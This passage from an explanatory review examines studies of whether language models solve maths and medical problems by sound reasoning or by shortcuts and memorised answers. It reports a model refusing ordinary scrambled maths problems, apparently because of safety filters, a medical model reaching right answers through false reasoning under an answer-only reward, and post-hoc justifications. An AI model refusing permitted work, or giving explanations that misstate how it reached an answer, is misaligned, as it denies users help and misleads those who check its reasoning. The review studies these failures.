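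The results are less informative about wrong rules, because Yao and colleagues didn't choose the numbers to expose any. In one problem, Alicia and Beth cycle towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. In every changed version, their speeds add up to 30, so the answer is always 1.5 times Alicia's speed. A model that had learned "multiply Alicia's speed by 1.5" would answer every version correctly. In another problem, about the angle between two lines, the answer is 45 degrees in every version, so a model could pass by memorising it.

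Results on school word problems depend heavily on which problems researchers choose and how they change them. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes the numbers in a problem, keeps them small and recalculates the answer. Three open models lost 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, but mostly stayed near or above 98 percent on two collections of simpler problems.

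The researchers used only problems that had been solved correctly in their original form, so the starting score was 100 percent. A model that solves every problem 90 percent of the time would appear to lose ten points if it tried the same problems again. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since scores barely fell on the simpler collections, whose problems were selected the same way. A second attempt at the unchanged GSM8K problems would show how much of the loss selection explains.

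*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found a much smaller effect with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Across 1,000 pairs of original and modified school problems, the model's accuracy when reasoning in words was 1.3 points lower on the modified versions.

New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, in which case a failure is weak evidence of a wrong method. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid this by keeping the mathematics the same and scrambling the text of AIME problems, for example by spelling every word backwards. They tell the model how to unscramble it. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mainly because it refused to answer, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its safety filters.

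Scrambling a problem's text is a good way to test whether a model can cope with unusual text, but a poor way to detect flawed methods, because a model that unscrambles the problem can then use the same wrong rule or recite the same memorised answer as before.

### Medical answers with explanations

Medical exams are usually multiple choice, which makes it easier to reach a right answer for a wrong reason. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. The reward depended on the chosen letter and on the format, length and repetitiveness of the text, but not on whether the reasoning was valid. They report seeing the model reach the right letter through illogical or false reasoning, but they don't say how often.

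Researchers can also mark the explanation separately from the answer. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had medical experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions. Experts then scored explanations from twelve models, whose averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 out of 1. A judge model that saw only the explanations gave scores between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores for individual answers correlated only weakly with the experts'. When the judge was also given the experts' reasoning, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. Without expert reasoning for comparison, a judge model can evidently score a fluent medical explanation too highly.

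In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. They asked six models 150 exam questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23 percent of the deletions changed the answer. The figure was 21 percent when the original answer was right and 40 percent when it was wrong.

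Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That may be true, but sound reasoning could produce the same result. A careful doctor who sees three signs that each point to the same diagnosis would use all three, and would still give that diagnosis if one were missing. Questions with many such clues are also easier, which could explain why right answers changed less often.

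Some answers would also have changed without any deletion. When the researchers repeated unchanged questions, OpenBioLLM gave the same answer only 73 percent of the time, so chance could account for much of the 28 percent of its answers that changed after a deletion. MedGemma repeated its answer 96 percent of the time but changed it after 23 percent of deletions, so chance is less likely to explain those changes.

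Researchers could run a stronger test by deleting all the cited clues together and comparing the result with deleting the same number of uncited ones. They could also replace a clue with one that points to a different diagnosis. Unlike renaming the trains, this should change the answer a sound method gives. Either test would show more clearly whether the answer depends on the clues cited in the explanation. To link a failure to answer-only rewards, researchers would also need to compare models trained under different rewards.

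### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence that models can reason soundly comes from mathematical proofs. *Gödel Test* (2025) gave GPT-5 five fairly easy unproved statements, each with one or two relevant papers. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs of three but failed on the other two, which required combining ideas from different papers. It tended to follow the structure of an existing proof closely, even when another approach would have been more natural. By late 2026, the strongest models were writing long proofs of research-level results that proof checkers such as Lean accepted.

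A working proof checker rejects any invalid step, so these proofs show that a model trained on checked results can reason soundly over many steps. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for proofs of results that nobody had proved before.

It is less clear how much can be learned from these tests about answer-only rewards, because the companies that build the models disclose only part of their training. Outsiders can't tell how much of it rewarded final answers and how much rewarded complete proofs, where the reward depends on every step.

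An accepted proof also shows that a model can find a proof, but not how often it does, because the model may fail many times first and the checker discards the failures. Medical questions and worksheets of signed subtractions have no such checker to reject an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. GPT-5 used real rules to solve half of the hard train puzzles but still answered four puzzles with shortcuts, so one model can use both sound and flawed methods. Researchers could learn more by testing the models that write the newest proofs on the renamed train puzzles, or on problems changed so that a familiar method no longer works.
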